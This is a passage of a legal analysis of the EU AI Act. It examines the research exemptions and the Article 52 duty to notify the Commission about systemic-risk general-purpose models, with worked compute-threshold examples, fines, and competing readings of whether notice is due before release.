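The company's best argument rests on Article 3(63). A model that designs experiments is literally "used for research", so the company could say that it has no general-purpose model until it places one on the market. The regulator could reply that the exception concerns models still under development, as the word "prototyping" suggests. It could also cite recital 97's rule on integration, which would end the exception once the company put the research system into service, but this second argument relies heavily on a recital.

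If a university uploads a model's weights alongside a scientific paper, and the upload places the model on the market, Articles 2(8) and 3(63) immediately stop applying. Wernick and Meding think Article 2(6) doesn't exclude the model either, even though that exclusion has no time limit and the researchers built the model for science. In their view, Article 2(6) covers only putting a model into service, and publication is a different act.

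Once a model's weights are public, it is hard to maintain that science is still its sole purpose, because anyone may download them and use them for anything. In 2023, Philipp Hacker and two co-authors, whom Pistillo cites, reached the same conclusion about public releases. Article 2(6) excludes the model itself from the Act, however, so one could argue that what its owner later does with it makes no difference.

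A licence that permits only research would strengthen the university's position. But Wernick and Meding note that a general-purpose model with such a restriction would not count as open source under the Commission's Guidelines. The university would then lose the exemption from some of the paperwork. It might do better to argue that publishing a paper and its materials is not a commercial activity.

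### Researchers who publish and firms that do not

Wernick and Meding argue that the Act applies to academic research far more often than AI researchers realise. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, encourage authors to release code and models, and a demonstration on a website may turn a model into a system. Researchers can therefore lose the exclusions without noticing by following their field's normal publishing practices.

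Most of this argument depends on a broad reading of "commercial activity", which Wernick and Meding would extend to professional activity in general. They observe that public authorities can be providers, that many high-risk uses of AI are in public administration, and that the Act exempts personal, non-professional activity only for deployers. These points show that a university can be a provider, but not that it acts commercially whenever it shares results with other scientists. Under the Blue Guide's criteria, many academic releases should fall outside the Act.

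The danger is also smaller for general-purpose models than for high-risk systems, because few universities train large models from scratch. A university that fine-tunes someone else's model normally becomes a provider under the Guidelines only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Wernick and Meding themselves consider research organisations an unlikely priority for enforcement.

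Wernick and Meding's worry about excessive caution is more convincing. A university's lawyers may advise against publishing when the law is unclear, even if no regulator would object. Company researchers who release a model with a paper could also subject the whole project to the Act's duties before the product is ready. Wernick and Meding put the probability that the Act will influence research at more than 50%, an informed guess based mainly on the effect of the EU's data protection law on medical research.

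In its proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the Commission also recognised the need for guidelines on the research exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8), although Wernick and Meding say the Commission's main reason was medical AI. Interoperable Europe, an EU website on digital public services, reports requests for more detail on how the exemptions work in practice.

A generous interpretation would create the opposite problem, since companies could describe commercial development as science. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines "avoision", conduct on the border between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and catalogues ways firms might arrange their organisation and technology to reduce their duties under the Act. Wernick and Meding share the concern and want any relief for academic publishing to exclude companies trying to escape a provider's obligations.

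A company cannot extend the exclusion in Article 2(8) by calling a product a "research preview" or by moving its training team into a subsidiary called a research institute. If the subsidiary builds a model for the parent to sell, the parent is the provider when it places the model on the market.

The research label is more useful to a company that keeps its best model for itself. Such a company could cite Article 2(6) if it had a plausible scientific project, or the literal wording of Article 3(63) if it did not. The exclusions' limits would be less likely to apply to it than to a university that publishes a modest model, because most of those limits depend on release rather than capability.

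Internal records would often show that a label is false, for example because the same model was answering customers' questions or because managers had planned a product from the start. But Article 91, which lets the Commission demand documents, applies to providers of general-purpose models. A company that denies having such a model could contest the demand on that ground.

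## How the EU duty to notify works

Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission without being asked. The Commission thinks this duty applies while a model is still in training. Assuming for now that this interpretation is correct makes the procedure easier to follow.

### Which models the duty covers

The European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text from July 2026, places a model in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", so the standard rises as the leading models improve.

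Article 51(2) sets the presumption above 10^25 FLOP, and a developer can try to rebut it. The presumption applies only to general-purpose models. A company could train a weather model with three times that much compute and not have to give notice, because the model can do only one kind of task.

Article 52 ties the duty to high-impact capabilities and does not mention the compute figure. Read literally, it would require notice from a developer whose model matched the most capable models with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. The European Commission takes a narrower view in its Guidelines and currently recognises only two triggers: crossing 10^25 FLOP, and heavily modifying someone else's systemic-risk model. Developers therefore don't have to keep comparing their models with competitors'. But a small model distilled from a very capable one may stay below the threshold, and the Commission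 would then have to find it without a notification from the developer.

### When the two weeks begin

Article 52 requires the developer to notify "without delay" and within two weeks at most, so a company that has its figures ready should not wait until the last day.

Computing logs show the date on which a model crosses the threshold. The date on which it "becomes known" that a model will cross it is harder to determine, because the Act does not specify who must know or how certain they must be. The Commission says notice may be due once the provider "can reasonably foresee" that the model is "reasonably likely" to reach the threshold.

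The Commission's test is looser than the Act's wording suggests. A start-up with a 60% chance of raising the money for a very large training run does not know that the run will happen, but it might well call the run reasonably likely. If the start-up did not notify, a court could side with it. Still, the Commission's test has a practical advantage, since a company cannot escape it by declining to do the calculation.

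The Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it falls short, the developer should track actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission if the forecast reaches the threshold.

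The Guidelines do not set an earliest date for notification. Companies sometimes reserve data centres long before they decide what to train there. The duty to notify probably requires a budget for a particular model, with a size and a quantity of data, and not just a general intention to build something large.

The notice should give the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain any approximations behind it. The Guidelines do not call for a release date. The European Commission requires developers to file through an online platform, EU SEND, to keep the documents confidential.

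Some developers had already planned, started or trained such a model when Chapter V took effect on 2 August 2025. If they meant to release it after that date, the Commission expected them to give notice by 16 August.

### A worked example

Suppose a company plans a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute gives

C ≈ 6 × (4.0 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

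which is 3.6 times the threshold. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Developers of models that use only some of their parameters at a time have to count the operations differently. The Commission accepts any sound method, including one based on hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip, and U is the utilisation, the average share of peak speed that the chips achieve. With 16,000 chips, a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40%, the company's cluster performs 6.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP per day. The run passes 10^25 FLOP after about 18 days and finishes after about 65 days.

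If the company made its estimate 30 days before the start, the dates are as follows.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| −30 | The company estimates 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| −16 | Last day for notice based on the estimate |
| 0 | Pre-training begins |
| 18 | Training compute passes 10^25 FLOP |
| 32 | Last day for notice if only the actual crossing counted |
| 65 | Pre-training ends |

The company must therefore notify the Commission more than two weeks before training starts, and 81 days before pre-training ends. Without the words "will be met" in the Act, notice would be due on day 32, about halfway through pre-training. Both dates come well before any likely release, so the conflict with the Act's scope would exist even without the rule on forecasts.

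If the company delayed its calculation until the day before training began, the two-week deadline would fall on day 13, giving it about an extra month. The Commission's test of reasonable foresight should prevent this, because a company that reserves 16,000 chips for two months already has a fair idea of what they will compute.

Delays during training affect only one of the two deadlines. If utilisation drops to 30%, the run passes the threshold on day 24 and ends on day 87, but the model still needs the same total compute, so the deadline based on the estimate does not change.

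### What the developer must count

The first example is so far above the threshold that how compute is counted hardly matters. For a model closer to 10^25 FLOP, those details can determine whether the company has to give notice.

As a general rule, the European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This covers pre-training, fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic training data that are not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. If it starts from an existing model's weights, it must add the compute that went into those weights.

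Developers can leave out compute used for safety tests and other evaluations, failed experiments, and research that only added to the staff's knowledge. They can also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a language model's answers during post-training. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, so switching to lower-precision arithmetic does not reduce the total.

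Now suppose a second company plans a model with 150 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Pre-training will take 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. The company later decides on a large programme of post-training, in which the model writes 3 trillion tokens of practice answers and then learns from the best 1 trillion. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, against six for training on it. Each half of the programme therefore uses about 9 × 10^23 FLOP:

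9.0 × 10^24 + 0.9 × 10^24 + 0.9 × 10^24 = 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is now over the threshold, and the company would report 1.1 × 10^25 in its notice. If it forgot to count the compute used to write the answers, it would get 9.9 × 10^24 and conclude that it did not have to notify.

The deadline depends on when the company made its plans. If it budgeted for the post-training from the beginning, the first estimate should have included it, and notice was due around the start of pre-training. If the company chose the larger programme on day 40, the two weeks run from that decision and end on day 54. If the company failed to keep track, the two weeks still began when the model crossed the threshold, a little over halfway through post-training if the work went at an even pace.

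Advance estimates are inevitably rough. The Commission accepts a figure that the developer honestly believes is accurate within 30%, if the developer documents its assumptions. An estimate of 9.0 × 10^24 therefore allows for a true total between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

The Guidelines contain no instructions for this range. Under their wording, a developer notifies if its estimate reaches the threshold and otherwise keeps monitoring. A cautious developer might prefer to notify early, but Article 52 has no procedure for withdrawing a notice if the run is smaller than planned.

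It is also debatable whether compute used after release counts. The second company might release its model at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and do the extra post-training for an update six months later. The Commission regards the update as the same model and expects developers to monitor compute throughout, so it would want a notice. The company could point to recital 111, which describes training compute as including activities "prior to deployment". The Commission has the better argument, because the recital only gives examples and Article 51(2) refers simply to the compute used for the model's training.

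### When another company modifies the model

Under the Guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's systemic-risk model normally has to notify too if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model in the first example, that would be more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large.

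If a company modifying a model does not know and cannot estimate how much compute was used to train the original, the limit falls to a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company may therefore have to give notice for a much smaller change than if it knew the figure. This gives it a reason to find out, though the original developer may treat the figure as a trade secret.

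The one-third rule can also leave nobody responsible for notifying. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and another modifies it using a further 2.0 × 10^24. The modified model's total of 1.1 × 10^25 is over the threshold, but the first company's model was below it, and the Commission would not normally consider the second company a provider because it used less than a third of the original compute. The one-third figure is only indicative, however, and the Commission could still treat the second company as the provider if the modification significantly changed the model's capabilities or risks.

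### Contesting the classification

A developer that has to notify may argue at the same time that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. Article 52(2) allows this only "exceptionally", when the model's specific characteristics mean it presents no systemic risks, and the developer has to supply the evidence.

The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. Before training, a developer can support this only with forecasts, such as scores on standard tests predicted from the results of smaller models. The European Commission accepts such forecasts and strongly advises developers to add details of the model's design and training data. It then asks whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, a demanding standard.

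The Commission considers how the model compares with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and how far it exceeds the threshold. The company with the 1.08 × 10^25 model would have a fair chance of success if its rivals were using many times as much compute. The company with the 3.6 × 10^25 model would find it harder to succeed, but it still might with good evidence that the model's results are mediocre.

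A developer could instead concede that its model is highly capable but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Guidelines give no example of such an argument that would work, and they reject the most obvious one, which is that the developer has built or plans to build safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The Commission reasons that the risks are still there and that the developer must keep managing them. Safeguards count instead towards the duty to reduce systemic risks. This seems right, since almost every large developer could otherwise avoid classification by promising safeguards.

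Before rejecting a developer's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. The developer's obligations continue in the meantime, so it cannot use the procedure to delay them. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the systemic-risk duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. In the first example, on the Commission's reading, that moment is day 18 rather than day −30, when the company made its estimate.

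If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model leaves the class on the day the developer learns of the decision. The developer must notify again if the facts change substantially or if it discovers that it gave the Commission seriously incomplete or misleading information. The Commission may therefore reverse its decision if the finished model does much better on the tests than its developer predicted.

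The Act covers the reverse case less well, where the Commission rejects a developer's forecast of weak performance and the finished model does turn out to be weak. Article 52(2) provides for the developer to present arguments "with its notification", and only providers whose models the Commission has designated on its own assessment have the right to request a reassessment later. The developer can still send the Commission its test results, but the Act does not oblige the Commission to reconsider. Early notice therefore puts developers near the threshold at a disadvantage, because they must make their case when they have the least evidence.

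### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also place a model in the class by its own decision, which the Act calls designation. It has had this power since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines.

The Commission may designate a model that nobody has notified it about. The Guidelines set out the Commission's reading that, if a developer failed to report a model that met the condition for high-impact capabilities, the systemic-risk duties apply from the moment the model met that condition. If the company in the first example had not notified the Commission, and the Commission found out on day 200, the duties would still apply from day 18 on this reading. The company might also owe a fine.

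Under Article 52(4), the Commission may also designate a model below the compute threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, test results and number of business users. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The panel had recently held its first meeting as of the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

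In such a case the developer has done nothing wrong, and its duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. The developer may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons, and again six months after any refusal. Article 52(5) does not give this right to a developer whose model the Commission designated because the developer failed to notify it, although that developer could still challenge the decision in court.

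Designation could cover distilled models and modifications below the one-third threshold, which the duty to notify can miss. But it is a poor substitute for advance notice because some of the criteria, such as the number of business users, can be measured only after release.

### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for a provider that "intentionally or negligently" breaches the Act's provisions on general-purpose models. A missing or late notice under Article 52 counts as such a breach. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with a turnover above €500 million, 3% of turnover. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €300 million.

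The requirement of intention or negligence protects developers that forecast honestly. A developer would be hard to call negligent if it made a careful estimate of 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, recorded its assumptions and notified promptly when the plan changed. A developer that trained a very large model without making any estimate would have little defence.

Article 101 also covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. That wording follows a reference to formal requests under Article 91, so it is unclear whether it extends to a notice that the developer files unprompted. This may not matter much, because a notice with a false compute figure does not contain the information that Article 52 requires, and the Commission could penalise it as a breach of that article.

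When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the company made under a code of practice. A company that signs the Code must still give notice, because the Code covers other articles. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the company and hear its response. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

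### The threshold today

The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The Commission has been considering an amendment for more than a year, but its online text of Article 51 showed none as of 23 November 2026. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and it can do so by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require a new law.

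France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission's research centre, the JRC (2025), published six reports by outside experts on how to classify models, including one on compute thresholds. By February 2026 the Commission had made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold and that tens of models would probably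 exceed it in the coming months.

The argument for raising the threshold is that if systemic-risk models are those that match the most advanced, and the most advanced use ever more compute, a fixed threshold will gradually cover models that are far less advanced. The argument against is that developers keep learning to get more out of the same compute. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP today is more capable than one trained with that amount in 2023, and it is no less dangerous because other models have improved more. The Act's wording favours the first argument, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, neither company in the examples would have to notify it.

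Article 52(6) sets no deadline for the first version of the Commission's public list of systemic-risk models. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or designated any model. Its press release on the start of enforcement mentions neither, and the "first list" it announces names the signatories of a code on labelling AI-generated content.

Outsiders cannot tell which developers have notified the European Commission, or when. The Commission does report that its AI Office has received information from providers of the most advanced models since 2025. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions. The office must therefore have had some list of those providers by then, even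 if it was not public.

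## Whether the EU duty can bind before release

Under the European Commission's broad reading of Article 52, a developer may have to give notice before its training run has begun. Under the Guidelines, a notification "may be required before training is complete", when the developer has not yet placed the model on the market.

Some lawyers start with the Act's scope, which suggests that the duty cannot bind before release. *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Lee and Chaudhry, 2024) says that the Act "only regulates AI models that are placed on the EU market". That sentence summarises the Act and does not address early notice, but a developer that took it literally would file nothing until launch.

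### The case for waiting until release

A developer that wanted to wait could argue as follows.

1. The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose AI models on the Union market.
2. Before release the developer has placed nothing on the market, so it is not yet a provider.
3. Before release the model is still in research or development, so it is not yet a general-purpose AI model and cannot be a systemic-risk model.
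4. The Act does not apply to development before release.
5. Article 52 requires notice from the provider of a general-purpose AI model, so nobody owes any before release.

This argument is hard to defeat because a court that accepted any one of its three objections would have to postpone the duty until release. The objections are that, before release, there is no provider to file a notification, there is no general-purpose model to file one about, and the Act, including Article 52, does not apply to development.

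The argument also fits the type of law the AI Act is. Smuha, a law professor at KU Leuven, calls the Act "product safety legislation at heart" (Smuha, 2025), and such laws normally do not apply to a manufacturer until it sells a product.

### Whether there is a provider

Read literally, Article 3(3) makes a company a provider only on the day it places its model on the market.

The history of the definition of a provider supports the literal reading. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) quotes the draft Act as covering anyone who developed an AI system "with a view to placing it on the market". A developer would therefore have been a provider from the day it set out to build a product. The final Act requires actual placement on the market. Legislators may have had other reasons for the change, since the draft definition concerned only systems, but a court could not easily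 apply the draft's test to the final Act.

However, Article 54 requires a provider from outside the Union to appoint a representative in the Union *before* it places a model on the market. If a company became a provider only by placing a model on the market, this duty would begin too late for the company to comply. "Provider" must therefore sometimes include a company that is about to release its first model.

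The developer can answer that a company breaks Article 54 only if it releases a model without having appointed a representative. This is a good answer for Article 54 but a less convincing one for Article 52, which bases its deadline on a forecast about computing power and does not mention release.

The Commission could also reply that the Act already applies to established companies, so Article 52 makes them report their next models before release. Article 2 applies the Act to "providers placing on the market general-purpose AI models", which includes a company that already sells a chatbot in the Union. But Article 52, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* reproduces it, puts the duty on "the relevant provider", which more naturally means the provider of the model in question. The Commission's argument would also favour newcomers for no good reason, because a company whose first model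 was enormous would owe no early notice while its established rivals would.

### Whether there is a general-purpose model

The exception in Article 3(63) covers models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Wernick and Meding call the exception vague and ask what is meant by research before placing on the market.

The Commission could read the exception narrowly, so that it covers a model that researchers use as a tool but not a model that a company is training for sale. This would remove the objection. But when a company uses an unreleased model to automate its research, the Commission would want the opposite reading, in which the exception covers only models still under development, and it would find it hard to argue for both.

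*Recital 112*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports early notice more directly. It refers to "providers of general-purpose AI models" whose training has not yet finished. This wording evidently presupposes that a model can be a general-purpose AI model, and its developer a provider, during training.

The wording of Article 52 is less consistent. It begins with a model that "meets" the condition, then refers to a requirement that "will be met", and then requires the notice to demonstrate that the requirement "has been met". Nobody can demonstrate that about a training run that has not started. The Commission sensibly deals with this by asking for an estimate and an account of the method, but a developer could argue that the article as a whole covers only models that have already crossed the threshold.

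### Whether excluding development excludes the notice

Article 2(8) excludes development before release from the Act. A defender of early notice can reply that filing a notice is not development, since Article 52 lets the developer train its model as it likes and only requires it to tell the AI Office about the model. Other laws make the same distinction. Under American tax law, for example, a person who receives a large gift from abroad owes no tax on it but must report it.

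Pistillo's interpretation is compatible with this reply. He thinks development before any deployment arguably falls outside the Act, but he concludes only that such activities do not trigger the Act's application "per se". Another provision could still impose a duty on the company that carries them out.

The tax comparison has limits, though. American law has an express reporting rule for foreign gifts, and no provision puts such gifts outside the tax code altogether, whereas Article 2(8) excludes development from the whole Regulation. The event that triggers the notice, a company planning or carrying out a training run, is also part of development.

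Legislators could also have made an exception to the exclusion for notification, as they did for real-world testing in the last sentence of Article 2(8). A court might infer that they wanted no further exceptions, or it might suspect that they did not notice the problem when they added Chapter V to a law designed for AI systems.

The distinction between reporting and development supports a duty to notify before release better than it supports the Commission's wider position. Under the Guidelines, a provider must comply with all the duties for systemic-risk models once its model meets the condition, and must assess and reduce risks continuously from the start of pre-training. The Commission bases this on recitals 114 and 115, which call for measures throughout the model's lifecycle. These duties go much further than a notice because they affect how a company develops the model.

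Pistillo notes that Article 55, which contains these heavier duties, may apply to covered models before their public deployment, and he points to the Cambridge Commentary's chapter on Article 2 for the question of scope. The Code of Practice is more explicit. Its signatories commit to assessing risks during development, before a model reaches the market, and to continuing development only if they find the risks acceptable. But the Code is voluntary, and a company's commitment does not prove that the Act already required the same thing. A court could, without contradiction, uphold early notice and hold that the heavier duties begin at release.

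### The words "will be met" and the two recitals

Courts avoid interpretations that leave a provision with no effect, and the Court of Justice often relies on this principle. The principle seems to settle the question here, because a duty that began only at release would appear to leave the words "will be met" with no effect.

On the developer's reading, the words would be much narrower than they look, but they would still have some effect. A company might release a model just below the threshold and then plan further training for an update. It would then know that a model already on the market will meet the condition. This could easily happen now that so much progress comes from post-training.

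The purpose stated in recital 112 is harder to reconcile with that reading. The information is meant to help the AI Office "anticipate the placing on the market" of systemic-risk models, and a notice that arrives after release cannot do that. The recital treats the information as especially important for models "planned to be released as open-source", so the drafters plainly had unreleased models in mind.

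The deadline is also hard to reconcile with a duty that begins only at release. The two-week period starts with a forecast that the model will cross the threshold or with the crossing itself, and for almost every systemic-risk model both come long before release. Under such a duty, either the notice would be overdue as soon as the developer owed it, or the two weeks would run from release, a date that Article 52 does not mention.

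Lawyers also hold that a specific rule prevails over a general one. This principle would favor Article 52, which concerns a single kind of notice, over Article 2, which concerns the whole Act. It is less useful here than usual because it resolves conflicts between rules that both apply, and Article 2 determines whether Article 52 applies at all. A court that found Article 52 clear could still treat it as an implied exception to the Act's general scope.

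The developer can also rely on recital 97 of the EU AI Act, under which the obligations for providers of general-purpose models "should apply once" the models are placed on the market. The drafters added that the exception for research and prototyping does not affect the duty to comply when a model later goes on the market. Both sentences suggest that the obligations begin at release. The Commission could cite the recital's statement that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the "relevant" obligations, but "relevant" is as ambiguous here as it is when applied to internal use.

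Neither recital can settle the dispute alone, because a recital may clarify an article but not depart from it. Pistillo cites cases such as *Nilsson* (1998) for this principle. Recital 112 explains wording in Article 52, and recital 97 explains wording in Article 2, so a court would have to choose between the articles themselves. Recital 112 has the advantage of dealing with this particular duty, whereas the drafters of recital 97 were describing obligations in general and may not have been considering notification.

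### Clear law before fines

Even a court that favoured early notice might hesitate to uphold a fine against a developer that had waited. In *Könecke* (1984), the Court of Justice held that a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis, even outside criminal law. Article 52 may not be clear enough, because it seems to conflict with two definitions and an exclusion.

Christoph Winter, general editor of the Cambridge Commentary, said when the Institute for Law & AI announced the commentary that many of the Act's most consequential provisions for frontier AI "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act institutionalises uncertainty about systemic risk rather than resolving it, turning the concept into a "flexible yet uncertain legal category". A developer near the threshold may therefore be unsure whether its model is covered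 and when its duties begin.

The Commission can reply that it published its interpretation in July 2025, a year before it could fine anyone. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes the Guidelines as "a de facto standard for compliance", so a large developer could hardly claim to be surprised. Bad legal advice would also be a weak excuse. In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company could be fined even if its lawyers had wrongly told it that its conduct was lawful.

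But the Commission's opinion does not make the law clear. The Court could confirm that the duty binds before release but cancel the fine in the case before it. Later developers could then no longer argue that the law was unclear. The Commission has only been able to fine providers since August 2026, so such a judgment is probably years away.

### Three readings

Under the *training reading*, every developer owes notice once it knows that its model will meet the condition, whatever it plans to do with the model. This reading takes "will be met" literally and gives the AI Office the most information. Its main difficulty is that a duty that does not depend on release cannot depend on where the model is released, so a laboratory in Asia that trained a large model purely for its home market would have to notify the AI Office. Article 2 covers providers that place models on the market "in the Union",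 and a court is unlikely to accept a duty that has no connection with the Union.

Under the *release reading*, nobody has to give notice until the model is on the market. This reading fits the definitions best and is easy to apply. A developer could cite the European Commission's web page on the Guidelines, which mentions the duty to notify in a passage on models placed on the market after 2 August 2025, though the passage is too loosely worded to be strong evidence. However, the release reading defeats the stated purpose of recital 112.

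Under the *intention reading*, the duty binds during training, but only if the developer intends to release the model in the Union. Such a developer counts as a provider before release, much as it does under Article 54. The intention to release supplies the missing connection with the Union. This reading also fits recital 112, because the AI Office can only anticipate a release that somebody is planning. The Commission came close to this reading when Chapter V took effect, as it expected early notices from developers that meant to release their models after that date.

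The intention reading has the least support in the text. Legislators dropped the phrase "with a view to" from the definition of a provider, and Article 52 does not mention a developer's plans for release.

Intentions are also easy to hide. A company could postpone its formal decision about Europe until the week before launch and claim that it had no plans until then. The AI Office would have to look for other evidence, such as contracts with European customers or a habit of releasing every model worldwide. The Commission already asks whether a developer can "reasonably foresee" crossing the compute threshold. It could ask the same about a release in the Union, and the date of the formal decision would then matter less.

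On balance, the intention reading is the most convincing of the three, because the training reading is too broad and the release reading makes early notice impossible. But the intention reading is only slightly more convincing than the release reading. A court that started with the definitions would probably choose the release reading, while one that started with the purpose of the duty, as the Court of Justice often does, would probably choose the intention reading.

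### Breach in hindsight

One might try to avoid the choice by judging compliance only once a model is released. A developer would not be in breach before release, but on launch day the Commission could find that the developer should have notified it months earlier.

Ordinary product duties appear to work this way. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes Article 17, which requires a provider of a high-risk AI system to have quality procedures for handling data, including operations performed "before and for the purpose of the placing on the market". The provider has to do this work before the sale, but it breaks the law only if it sells without having done it. A company that skips the work has therefore done nothing wrong if it shelves the product, and if it discovers the omission a month before launch, it can still correct it.

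A developer cannot fix a missed notice in the same way. If notice was due before training began, a notice sent just before launch would be late, and the developer could avoid a breach only by keeping the model off the EU market. The Commission might accept any notice it received before release, but that would replace the Article 52 deadline with a duty to notify before release.

Looking back would not necessarily be retroactive punishment, because Article 52 was in force during the training and a developer that was planning a European release could have complied. A developer that had no such plan would have a much stronger objection, because it would be liable for not notifying the Commission when that was lawful. Looking back is therefore fair only if the developer could already foresee a release in the Union. This amounts to the intention reading, except that the Commission would have to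 wait for the release before it could act.

The Act's copyright rules raise a similar question. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says it is unsettled whether a provider's copyright policy must cover training outside the Union for a model it later places on the Union market, although recital 106 supports the view that it must. The Commission wants the policy to apply throughout the model's lifecycle, so a release in the Union would make a company answerable for what it did earlier and elsewhere. Applying a duty to conduct before release is easier to justify for copyright, because the training data still shape the model on sale, whereas a late notice does not change the model.

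### Three difficult cases

The company in the earlier worked example planned a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting from the start of training, its model passed the threshold on day 18. On the Commission's reading, the company had to give notice by day −16. The table shows the result under each reading for three variations of this example.

| Case | Training reading | Release reading | Intention reading |
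|---|---|---|---|
| The company abandons the run on day 10 | Notice due by day −16 | No notice | Due by day −16 if the company planned a release in the Union |
| The company never intends to release the model | Notice due by day −16 | No notice, unless internal use counts as placing on the market | No notice, unless internal use counts as placing on the market |
| A foreign company decides on day 200 to enter the Union on day 230 | Notice due by day −16 | Due on day 230 at the earliest | Due by day 214 |

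If the company abandons the run on day 10, it has used about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, little more than half the threshold. It can still be in breach, even though the model never reached the systemic-risk class, because Article 52 depends on what the company knew at the time, and on day −16 it expected to finish. A large fine would be hard to defend, though, because the gravity of the breach affects the amount.

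If the company gives up on day 30 instead, the model has already passed the threshold. On the Commission's wider position, the company would have been subject to all the systemic-risk duties for twelve days because of a half-trained model that nobody had used. This is a reason to consider early notice separately from when the heavier duties begin.

The intention reading does not cover a model that never leaves the company. The company could use it for years to design other models without the AI Office ever hearing of it. The gap is smaller if Pistillo is right that a company can place a model on the market by putting an internal system built on it into service in the Union. A company that planned to use such a system there would then be planning to place the model on the market, and would have to give notice before training. A company with all its staff outside the Union would still not have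 to give notice.

The training reading works worst for the foreign developer, whose notice would already be 216 days late on the day the company first thought of selling in Europe. Under the release reading, the AI Office would learn of the model on launch day, or as late as day 244 if the two weeks ran from release. The intention reading gives the most sensible result, because the AI Office would receive notice at least sixteen days before launch.

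However, Article 52 does not set this date, because the model met the requirement on day 18. To reach it, a court would have to hold that the duty first applied when the company made its plan and that the two weeks ran from then. Even so, the AI Office might get very little warning. A company that decided on a Monday to launch on Friday could argue that it had two weeks to file, though the words "without delay" should prevent it from taking the full two weeks.

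### How legislators could settle the matter

The Commission cannot settle the dispute alone. It can adjust the thresholds and indicators in Article 51, but not the Act's scope or definitions. It could revise the Guidelines to make clear that early notice depends on a foreseeable release in the Union. Developers would then know when to expect enforcement, but the revision would not bind a court. A lasting solution requires Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

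The amendment could be short. It could provide that, for the purposes of Article 52 only:

- "provider" includes anyone who develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, with a view to placing it on the Union market;
- a model counts as a general-purpose AI model during training if its developer expects it to meet the rest of the definition;
- the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not affect the duty to notify.

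Each provision would answer one of the developer's objections, so legislators would need all three.

They would also have to change the deadline for developers that decide late to release in the Union. The two weeks could run from the day the developer can foresee both crossing the threshold and releasing the model there. A minimum notice period before launch would stop companies from releasing a model days after deciding to, but it would also force some of them to wait, which Article 52 does not do now. To allow for forecasts, the notice should show that the requirement "has been or will be met", and a developer that abandons a training run should be able to withdraw its notice.

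These changes would apply only to Article 52, so they would not extend the heavier duties to the training period. Legislators who wanted developers to assess and reduce risks during training would have to require that separately, and would face more opposition because such duties interfere with research far more than a notice does.

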